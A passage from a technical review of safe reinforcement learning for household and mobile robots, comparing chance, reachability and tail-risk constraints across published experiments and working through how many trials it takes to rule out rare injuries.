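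SCPO then limits the average of this maximum over episodes. Policies A and B never have more than one harmful event in an episode, so the average maximum is 0.1 for both, and the constraint doesn't distinguish between them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) try to fix this in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* by limiting the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance. With k = 10, this gives 0.1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1 for Policy A and 0.1 + 10 × 9.99 = 100 for Policy B, so a limit of 50 separates them. By Cantelli's inequality, which Canary also uses, at least 90% of Policy A's episodes and 99.9% of Policy B's stay within these values. The researchers settled for a limit that holds with high probability because they consider a strict limit at every step impractical in a random environment, where the cost of a step may have no upper bound. As with Canary, there is no data on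 Policy B's harm for the method to use until somebody gets hurt.

### Sauté RL: giving the policy its unspent budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned the almost-sure constraint into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no Lagrange multiplier. They change the training environment and leave the learning algorithm as it is:

1. The policy sees the unspent part, z, of its budget d, as it does under a chance constraint on total cost.
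2. While z is at least 0, the policy earns its normal reward.
3. Once z falls below 0, the policy receives a fixed penalty n at every remaining step, whatever it does.

If n were infinite, a policy with any chance of overspending would have an infinitely bad average result. Sootla and colleagues prove that if at least one policy avoids such a result, the best policy in the altered environment is also the best policy under the almost-sure constraint.

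No algorithm can train with an infinite penalty, and a finite one again lets enough reward outweigh the harm. Suppose Policy B's injury happens with 50 steps left and the penalty is 200 per step, the value that Sootla and colleagues used for a simulated double pendulum. An injury then subtracts 10,000 from that episode's return, but if it happens in 1 episode in 1,000, the average return falls by only 10. If the movement that causes the injuries adds more than 10 to the average reward per episode, training will keep it.

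A larger penalty should help, but only up to a point. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers attribute this rise to numerical problems, because the normal cost of a step is between 0 and 1. A few episodes also exceeded the budget in a simulated navigation task.

The unspent budget gives useful warning when harm builds up gradually. With a budget of 1, one knock would use up Policy A's budget, and the policy could then move carefully for the rest of the episode. Policy B's budget stays full until the injury and then drops straight from 1 to −99, so it gives no warning.

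Sootla and colleagues also trained one policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it worked at several budgets without retraining. An owner could therefore tighten the limit on a robot already in use. They acknowledge that the approach doesn't prevent violations during training and can be too restrictive.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a robot may never exceed its budget, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if the robot may exceed the budget slightly and costs are not too large.

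### Reachability: can the robot still avoid failure?

Severe harm often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a robot moves towards a standing person at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 m to stop. If the gap is 0.15 m, the robot has not yet touched the person, but braking cannot prevent the collision. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the states from which a policy can stay safe indefinitely the "feasible set". From any state outside it, no policy can avoid a violation.

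Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, finds this set. The designer first defines a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here it can be the gap to the person in metres. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the robot does its best to stay safe:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

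With a gap of 0.15 m, the value is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so the collision is unavoidable. With a gap of 0.40 m, the value is 0.15 and the robot can still stop in time.

A program can learn these values without knowing the physics, because the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the best value the robot can reach next. During training, the policy pursues reward without any safety penalty where the value is positive, and tries only to recover where it is negative. This also handles episodes that start in danger, such as when a child is already leaning on the arm. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that a plain limit on every state is impossible to meet from such a start.

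The learned value is less strict than it looks when outcomes are random. The minimum covers time, but the usual learning rule takes an average over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\; E_{s'}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes the learning converge. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0.5 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and to an injury with a value of −1 in the remaining case. The average is 0.4985, so the action counts as safe even though it injures people as often as Policy B does. The average would be negative only if the injury's value were below about −500, so the result again depends on the number the designer assigns to an injury. Zhao, Li and colleagues likewise class reachability methods as controlling violations only in expectation. Using the worst next state in a stated set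 instead of the average would count the injury however rare it was.

### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* applies reachability to VLAs. Camera images don't include a safety margin, so the method estimates one. First, a person or the simulator records whether anything unsafe happened in each training episode. A separate vision-language model then scores each image from 0 to 1 on several hazards. For a wheeled robot, these are closeness to an obstacle, contact, heading, room to manoeuvre and hidden obstacles, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

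For the household robot, the scorer uses SafeVLA's five kinds of unsafe behaviour. It gives dangerous equipment a weight of 5 and blind-spot collisions a weight of 2, whereas SafeVLA counts each as 1. In both cases the weighted scores add up to a severity ρ between 0 and 19. A logistic regression fits two numbers, a and b, to predict the episode's bit from ρ, and the margin is −(aρ + b).

These labels are weak because the regression counts every image from an unsafe episode as unsafe, including those from well before the accident. In household navigation, the scorer ranks an unsafe image as more severe than a safe one about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure may understate the scorer's quality, because it could be checked only against the same crude labels. For the wheeled robot, where the simulator provides the true distances, the best result for images near contact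 was 61%.

A critic then learns the safety value from stored experience, so one accident can contribute to many updates. If the safety value of the policy's intended action is above a threshold, the policy trains only on reward. Otherwise it trains only to raise the safety value, weighted by β, which works like a Lagrange multiplier on an average-cost budget. That budget is 2.32 for household navigation, about the same as SafeVLA's. Unlike SafeVLA's multiplier, β never drops below 0.5, so the policy always has some incentive to recover.

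The tests used five simulated benchmarks, with 200 evaluation episodes each. In Dubins-VL, a small network, instead of a full VLA, steers a car around circular obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives past a cylinder to a coloured ball. In Franka-Reach, an arm reaches around a cylinder on a table. The other two benchmarks are SafeVLA's household tasks. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violations.

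| Benchmark | Average cost, SafeVLA | Average cost, ShieldVLA | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 2.66 | 1.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 14.6 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Household fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Franka-Reach | 13.4 | 3.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in every benchmark. Its success rate was 0.13 higher on average. Its costs in the table were 21% to 74% lower, with a mean reduction of 47%, which is less than the paper's headline figure of 57%.

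The paper gives no worst-episode cost, no CVaR and no separate rate of unsafe episodes. Under its strict definition of success, though, a success rate of 68% means that at most 32% of episodes contained a violation. Zhang and colleagues measured 86.5% success for SafeVLA at finding objects when violations did not count against it, compared with 59% under the strict definition here. If the two tests are otherwise alike, roughly a quarter of SafeVLA's episodes reached the object but broke a safety rule on the way.

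The margin also affects how cautious the robot becomes. When the developers replaced it with a signal that only marks collisions, the average cost fell further, from 6.90 to 2.80 for the wheeled robot and from 3.50 to 1.20 for the arm. Success also fell, from 0.54 to 0.31 for the wheeled robot and from 0.45 to 0.25 for the arm. According to the paper, the gate switches to recovery too early because this signal does not change as the robot approaches a collision.

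Like other cost critics, this one learns where danger begins only from the states the policy visits. *ShieldVLA* acknowledges that when unsafe events are very rare, someone in effect has to set the gate's threshold by hand. It describes its safety claims as empirical, not formal, and leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

### Checking actions at run time

A safety layer can also check a trained policy's actions while the robot works, without retraining. In *VLSA*, a vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, depth cameras locate it, and the software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper each in an ellipsoid. A solver then picks the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps the ellipsoids apart. In 1,600 simulated episodes, this raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, or from 18.7% to 77.9% when the gripper could move but not rotate.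 A theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system misidentified or misplaced the obstacle, or because another part of the arm hit something. Avoiding the next collision can also leave the robot stuck. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a "safe dead end" if it looks harmless but leaves the policy no safe way to finish. Their method reranks a VLA's candidate actions to avoid these, and it lowered average cost by 1.9% to 57.5% in six household settings.

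### A person can step into any robot's path

The braking example assumed that the person stood still. If the person may walk towards the robot at up to 2 metres per second, they can cover 1 m in the half second the robot takes to stop, so the robot must keep a gap of 1.25 m to be sure it has stopped before they meet. For someone running at 5 metres per second, the gap grows to 2.75 m, which would be too large for the robot to work in most kitchens. At a quarter of its speed, the robot would need a gap of only about 0.27 m from the walker.

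Under a worst-case constraint, if the designer assumes no limit on how fast people can move, no gap between robot and person is large enough, and the robot can meet the constraint only by standing still. Even then somebody could trip over it, so the designer has to count only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. A usable constraint of this kind therefore depends on assumptions about what people will do, and it guarantees nothing if someone, such as a child, does something else.

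The methods with a safety guarantee in Zhao, He and colleagues' survey also rely on prior knowledge, such as the exact equations of motion, an accurate simulation of the system, or a perfect learned model. An engineer might have the exact equations for a robot arm, but nobody has any of these for the people in a home.

### A learned safety estimate can be wrong

Even within a stated set of events, a neural network that estimates safety makes mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no reinforcement learning method based on learned reachability that came with error bounds. But engineers can test and correct the network afterwards.

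*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to correct a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. The method measures the network's errors on sample states, finds a margin large enough to cover nearly all of them, and treats a state as safe only if its estimated value exceeds that margin. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a state in the corrected safe set is unsafe is at most ε.

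That is a chance constraint with δ = ε. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a policy that injured someone from 1 in 1,000 starting states, as Policy B might, could pass the test. The probability also applies only to states drawn the same way as the test sample, so it would not carry over to a busier home.

Other papers report the same limit. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that conformal guarantees remain probabilistic, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that they need not cover the worst case. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the filter while the robot runs, so that it takes over sooner after poor recent predictions, and describes the guarantee as soft. When people are involved, the robot may also mispredict what they will do. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted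 Inference* (2026) tests these two sources of error separately for a simulated vehicle and pedestrian, which lets the vehicle move more freely than a combined test would.

Some verification methods try to prove that the network is right for every state in a region. They have to track whole sets of inputs through each layer, which is already difficult for small networks and much harder for a VLA with billions of parameters.

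Trials can't establish certainty without a further assumption. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on learning the smallest budget that a robot can be certain to keep. The guarantee in that work assumes that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1 in 1,000, enough harmless trials would be convincing evidence that an injury was impossible, but nobody knows such a minimum for injuries.

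A limit built into the hardware doesn't depend on a learned estimate. If a robot's motors are too weak to exceed 50 newtons, the Class I limit, it stays within that limit in every episode, whatever the VLA commands. A knife in the gripper can still be dangerous at that force.

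## Do tail-aware constraints make the worst episodes safer in experiments?

Researchers often train a policy with a limit on the cost of its worst episodes and then report only its average cost. Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks derived from Safety Gym. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and compared the average cost of the ten costliest with a budget of 25, the usual limit on the average over all episodes.

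### Worst episodes under an average-cost budget

The experiments began with five standard algorithms that constrain average cost. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS. FOCOPS computes an ideal constrained update and then fits the policy network to it.

The tasks were navigation problems. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a goal past fixed hazard zones, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each kind of violation in a step adds 1 to that step's cost, so the budget allows about one violation every 40 steps.

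| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC with multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO with multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO with multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO with multiplier | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC with multiplier | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
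| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO with multiplier | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Costs in the worst 10% of episodes were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the ordinary limit on average cost, so the results mostly show that constrained training failed to enforce the limit it was given.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its average cost of 19 met the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes produced nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. CPO also earned only about a ninth of the best algorithms' reward, so it met the average budget without doing much of the task.

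### Stronger constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger or tail-aware constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

- a reachability critic that switches the policy from seeking reward to avoiding danger (13 runs);
- an unspent budget in the state, as in Sauté RL (4 runs);
- a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the worst of the ten latest episodes (12 runs);
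- a quantile critic that estimates the tail of future cost for each action (9 runs).

All four failed in the same way. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, reward fell towards 0, but the worst 10% of episodes on PointGoal1 still cost more than about 130 on average, compared with 110 for TRPO with an ordinary multiplier, which completed the task. On PointButton1, the two kinds of constraint tested left reward near 0 and the tail cost between 200 and 420.

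One possible explanation, according to Tetteh and Fleming, is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing cost also discourages the task. This would explain the lost reward but not the high cost. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stopped away from them would incur no further cost. Training failed to find even that behavior, which suggests that the algorithms were at fault as well as the task. Each configuration was also trained only once.

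### ORAC on an easier version of the task

McCarthy and colleagues got much better results on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They shortened episodes to 400 steps and set the budget at 10, which allows the same rate of violations as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. They compared SAC with a multiplier on average cost, WCSAC, and their own method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic). Like WCSAC, ORAC constrains CVaR, but during training it tries actions that might turn out better than its critics currently estimate. They trained each method ten times and tested each final policy for 100 episodes.

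| Method and what it limits | PointGoal1 reward | Average cost | Worst 25% | PointButton1 reward | Average cost | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, average cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 33.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, worst 50% | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, worst 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
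| ORAC, worst 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The tail-aware methods cut the cost of the worst 25% of episodes by about two thirds. On PointGoal1, ORAC just met its limit of 10 on those episodes and earned 7% less reward than SAC. On PointButton1, both methods slightly exceeded the limit, and ORAC earned 23% less reward than SAC.

These results can be compared with the 38 failed runs because the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is at most 2.5 times that of the worst 25%. It reaches that limit when the worst 10% account for all of the cost. ORAC's worst 10% on PointGoal1 therefore averaged between 10 and 25, or at most 2.5 times its budget. None of the standard algorithms in the first table did better than 4.4 times. However, McCarthy and colleagues trained for 5 million steps, compared with 1 million in Tetteh and Fleming's standard runs, and also lengthened the simulator's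 time steps to speed up learning. Some of the earlier failures may therefore come from too little training.

It is less clear whether the benefit came from constraining the tail. SAC missed its average budget, so the comparison includes no policy that met one. On PointGoal1, ORAC's average cost was 75% lower than SAC's, while its cost in the worst 25% of episodes was 68% lower. ORAC therefore reduced cost overall but did not shrink the tail relative to the average. A stricter average budget, perhaps 4 instead of 10, might have done the same, but the researchers did not test one.

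ORAC's exploration helped more in the small maze mentioned earlier. The short path costs 2 if a hidden guard is absent and 20 if it is present, the long path always costs 4, and the constraint limits the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to 5. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, WCSAC found the long path in 60% of its training runs and ORAC in all of them. When the guard appeared in 10%, WCSAC found it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. SAC took the short path every time, because that path's average cost, 4.7 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, was within the limit.

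McCarthy and colleagues also tested controllers that heat and cool a building through random power cuts, which they can prepare for but not prevent. The cost measures how far the temperature strays from the desired one, and its limit was 720, or 1 degree for each of the 720 hourly steps in a month. In the worst 5% of months, the cost averaged 861 for SAC, 700 for WCSAC and 703 for ORAC. The tail-aware controllers, WCSAC and ORAC, met the limit but more than doubled the penalty for drawing power from the grid.

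### Locomotion: safe tails without a tail constraint

Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst episodes were safe on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Their method, OQ-SAC, is adapted from ORAC and penalizes the highest-cost quarter of the outcomes that its critics predict. It uses a fixed weight on cost, chosen separately for each task, so it is a penalty method, not strictly a constrained one. Each cell in the table gives the reward, then the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, again with a limit of 25.

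| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC with multiplier | PPO with multiplier | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC met the limit in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. But SAC with an ordinary average-cost multiplier also met it in every run on Ant and Walker2d. WCSAC does constrain the tail, but its tail was far worse than OQ-SAC's on Hopper.

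Two further comparisons separate the effect of the tail penalty from everything else:

- The researchers replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with a penalty on average cost and kept the rest of the method. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the tail remained safe in every run. On Hopper, the reward was higher too, at 1,246 instead of 877.
- They trained SAC and PPO with average-cost budgets of 10 and 5 instead of 25. SAC then had a safe tail on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO had one on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the best safe SAC policy earned 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. These were single runs, so they show that a stricter average can work, not that it does so reliably.

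Locomotion tasks are also a mild test of rare harm because they involve so little randomness. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes that identical actions in these tasks produce identical outcomes, so its experiments add random noise to every action to create some risk. Tetteh and Fleming tested their policies without random actions, so outcomes varied mainly with the starting position. A robot that stays below a speed limit from most starting positions has learned a consistent way of moving, but an injury more often depends on something the robot does not control, such as a person stepping into its path.

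### When could training control the tail?

OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. On three of them, its worst 10% of episodes cost more than those of SAC with an average-cost multiplier. For example, on PointPush1, where the robot must push an object to a goal, OQ-SAC met the budget with an average cost of 20, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204, so they caused nearly all of the cost.

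The researchers suggest that training can control the tail when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and successful. In one test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and it earned high reward in most of them. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward.

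Frequent safe successes plausibly help by giving an algorithm something to imitate, but they were not enough to make the worst episodes safe when researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within the budget and earned high reward, yet the worst 10% averaged a cost of 40.9. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the robot earned no reward and the worst 10% averaged 116. With eight hazards, only 34% were within budget and the worst 10% averaged 177. Each setting had only one training run.

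Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association, not a necessary or sufficient condition. In their experiments, the tail was controllable in all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the outcome. Most results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the tail uses ten episodes. The robots also received a short list of sensor readings instead of camera images and had only one cost to limit, so the findings may not carry over to a VLA.

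### Canary and the 2% limit

A chance constraint is simpler to test, because researchers only have to count the episodes that exceed a threshold. Tangri and Calliess required that at most 2% of episodes exceed a cost limit, and trained each method 30 times on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs with a limited battery. PointGoal is their version of PointGoal1. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid, and each icy tile it enters adds 1 to its cost.

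The experiments compared Canary with three other methods. CPO used an indicator cost, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrained CVaR. CPPO adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and CVaR-CPO uses a quantile critic. A training run counted as meeting the limit if its violation rate was at most 2% over the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt: runs within limit | Reward | PointGoal: runs within limit | Reward | IcyLake: runs within limit | Reward |
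|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CPO, indicator cost | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 3% | 48 | 47% | 7.3 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable method on EcoAnt and IcyLake and tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal. But on EcoAnt and PointGoal, it earned only about 6% of the reward that PPO earned without a constraint. On IcyLake, it earned two thirds of PPO's reward, while CPO earned 96% with a violation rate of 4.1%.

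The share of runs within the limit makes some near misses look like total failures. On EcoAnt, CPO scored 0% on this measure, although its violation rate was about 3.0%, only slightly above the allowed rate. CVaR-CPO's stricter definition of risk did not help because training failed to satisfy the constraint. Its violation rate was 3.8%, but at most 2% of episodes could have exceeded the cost limit if the CVaR constraint had held.

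Canary's safety margin came largely from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 runs ended still violating Canary's own condition on mean and variance, but 56 of them met the 2% limit. Canary's recovery updates, which only reduce cost, may explain part of the lost reward. Tangri and Calliess also varied the permitted probability on IcyLake, using 500 training runs, and the actual violation rates settled at a quarter to half of the permitted value.

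### Tests with robot models

He et al. trained a wheeled robot to navigate among obstacles with their method, VIA. Each step within a set distance of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and a collision ended the episode, so the policy incurred cost before it hit anything. The robot collided in 1.7% of test runs with VIA. Among the other methods, neither average-cost nor tail constraints consistently led to fewer collisions. The collision rate was 4% with RCPO, which limits average cost, and 12% and 24% with WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, which limit the tail. It was 36% for SAC with an average-cost multiplier, higher than for an unconstrained policy.

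The gap between VIA and RCPO is smaller than the 4.9-percentage-point spread in each method's results. RCPO also had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 versus 1.52). VIA's multiplier also reacts to average cost, so its advantage isn't clear evidence that a tail constraint helps.

The researchers then calculated how far each policy's actions could shift under small sensor errors. VIA's actions stayed within the safety margins in 99.1% of the states they checked, the best score. But an unconstrained policy that collided in 15% of its runs scored 98.4%, higher than RCPO's 97.4%, so the score does not predict collisions well. The researchers also ran VIA on a physical Clearpath Jackal robot.

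In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Toyota robot with an arm and a wheeled base to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, including a cylinder that moved at random. They applied risk measures to the reward, which included collision penalties, and set no separate budget for harm. They first trained a policy with exact information about its surroundings, then trained a second policy to copy it using a depth camera. In tests of 800 episodes per setting, the camera-based policies showed risk-aware behaviour, including better worst-case performance.

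The group's other task was to pick up a cube, and they could not train a policy for it with CVaR. They succeeded with the Wang metric, which gives bad outcomes more weight but still counts the good ones. Groom and colleagues point out that CVaR policies are known to be hard to train. When CVaR is applied to reward, only the worst outcomes count, so a robot learning to grasp gets little credit for its occasional successes. But ordinary PPO also failed on this task, so CVaR may not be the only reason.

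Tail-aware methods have a clearer advantage when averaging hides the danger. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) compares planners, which use a model of the world to search for each action instead of training a policy. In one of its four simulated tasks, the good and bad outcomes in a danger zone average out to 0, so a planner that uses averages has no reason to avoid the zone. A planner that used CVaR cut the tail cost by 97%. The task was designed to have this property, so the result shows that a tail measure can detect such danger, but not how often real tasks hide it this way.

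### Tail constraints judged by the average

Two other studies report large safety gains from tail constraints but measure them with averages. Keswani and colleagues trained on the CVaR of episode cost and had the lowest average cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 30 test episodes per training run. They did not report the CVaR of the finished policies in those comparisons. In a driving simulator, no method met their budget of 0.1 collisions or road departures per episode, which they attribute to traffic that varies in ways the car cannot control.

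In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the highest-cost samples. It matched the tail better than a normal distribution did. They describe the resulting policies as having zero constraint violations during training, but their training curves compare average cost with a budget of 25. A policy like CPO's on PointGoal1, with an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, would also be within that budget.

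### From the worst 10% to one in a million

Tetteh and Fleming limited the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is far too coarse a measure for rare, severe injuries. If a policy injured someone in one episode in a million, at a cost of 100, that average would be 0.001, well below their limit of 25.

Canary's results are also far from such rates. A 2% limit allows 20,000 violations in a million episodes, and the lowest rate any method achieved, 0.2% on EcoAnt, would mean 2,000. A violation on EcoAnt meant the robot used too much of its battery. The costs in the other simulated robot tasks came from speeding, entering marked zones or getting too close to obstacles, and none measured injury to a person.

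OQ-SAC's three HalfCheetah policies incurred no cost in 300 test episodes. A policy that did serious harm in one of every 10,000 episodes on average would still have a 97% chance of doing none in 300.

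## How many trials does it take to measure and limit a rare harm?

After 300 harmless episodes, a developer can be fairly confident only that a policy does harm in fewer than about 1% of episodes. Ruling out rarer harm takes far more episodes.

Testing a finished policy is easier than training one because the policy's rate of harm stays fixed during the test. In training, each update changes the policy, so the algorithm has to keep re-estimating the rate. It also has to estimate which change to the policy would lower that rate.

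### The rule of three

If each episode causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n harmless episodes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

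The table applies the rule to some of the rates discussed earlier, with episodes of five minutes.

| Rate to rule out | Harmless episodes needed | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 episodes (Policy B) | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 episodes | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 36 million | 3 million hours |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per episode (HSE's public limit on deaths) | 1.1 billion | 93 million hours |

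One robot would need about 340 years to run for 3 million hours. The fleet of 10,000 robots would need 36 days, but those robots would already be in people's homes, and any failure during the test would be a real injury.

A policy that meets the limit can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the policy's true rate is 1 in 100,000, it still has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in 30,000 episodes. A test that allows one harm needs about 47,000 episodes.

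The rule does not account for harm that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no adverse effects" claim to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A robot's log may record collisions but not a burn from a pan that the robot left on the floor.

The test must also resemble the robot's real work. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug trials, the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If a person is near the robot in 1% of 30,000 test episodes, only 300 episodes provide evidence about injuries. The upper limit on the injury rate in those situations is then 1%, rather than the 1 in 10,000 calculated from all the episodes.

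Choosing the best of several tested policies weakens the result further. If a developer tests 20 policies whose true rates are all at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer therefore needs fresh episodes to test the policy that does best.

### Relative variance

Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. A useful measure of an estimate's quality is its relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated. For the probability p of an event, estimated from N episodes, it is

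$$\frac{p(1-p)/N}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{pN} \approx \frac{1}{pN}$$

The expected number of harmful episodes is pN, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many harms the developer sees. For a rare event, a relative variance of 0.01, which is a standard error of 10% of p, takes about 100 harms. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that the Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated episodes. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 episodes on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

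The same calculation works for average cost. Policies A and B both have an average cost of 0.1, but it is much harder to measure for Policy B:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with any cost | 10% | 0.1% |
| Relative variance of the average, 500 episodes | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Episodes needed for a standard error of 10% | 900 | 99,900 |

With 500 episodes, the standard error of Policy B's average cost is about 1.4 times the average. Raising the cost assigned to an injury from 100 to 10,000 would not reduce this ratio, because the average and its standard error would both grow a hundredfold.

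### How the constraints compare

Tangri and Calliess worked out how relative variance grows for three ways of limiting the probability that episode cost passes a threshold. Each estimate uses only some of the N episodes in a batch:

- An indicator cost uses the episodes that pass the threshold. If their share is p, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN).
- CVaR at level α uses the worst fraction α of episodes, which gives 1/(αN).
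- The Cantelli bound in Canary uses every episode with any cost. If their share is f, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN).

Suppose a robot has some cost in 30% of its episodes and passes the threshold in 0.05%, and the designer sets α to 0.1%. In a batch of 10,000 episodes, the indicator estimate relies on about 5 episodes, the CVaR estimate on about 10, and the Cantelli bound on about 3,000. The same scaling applies to the gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the policy. In experiments on the small IcyLake grid, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR constraints grew as the permitted probability shrank, while the Cantelli constraint's relative variance stayed flat.

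The result rests on several assumptions:

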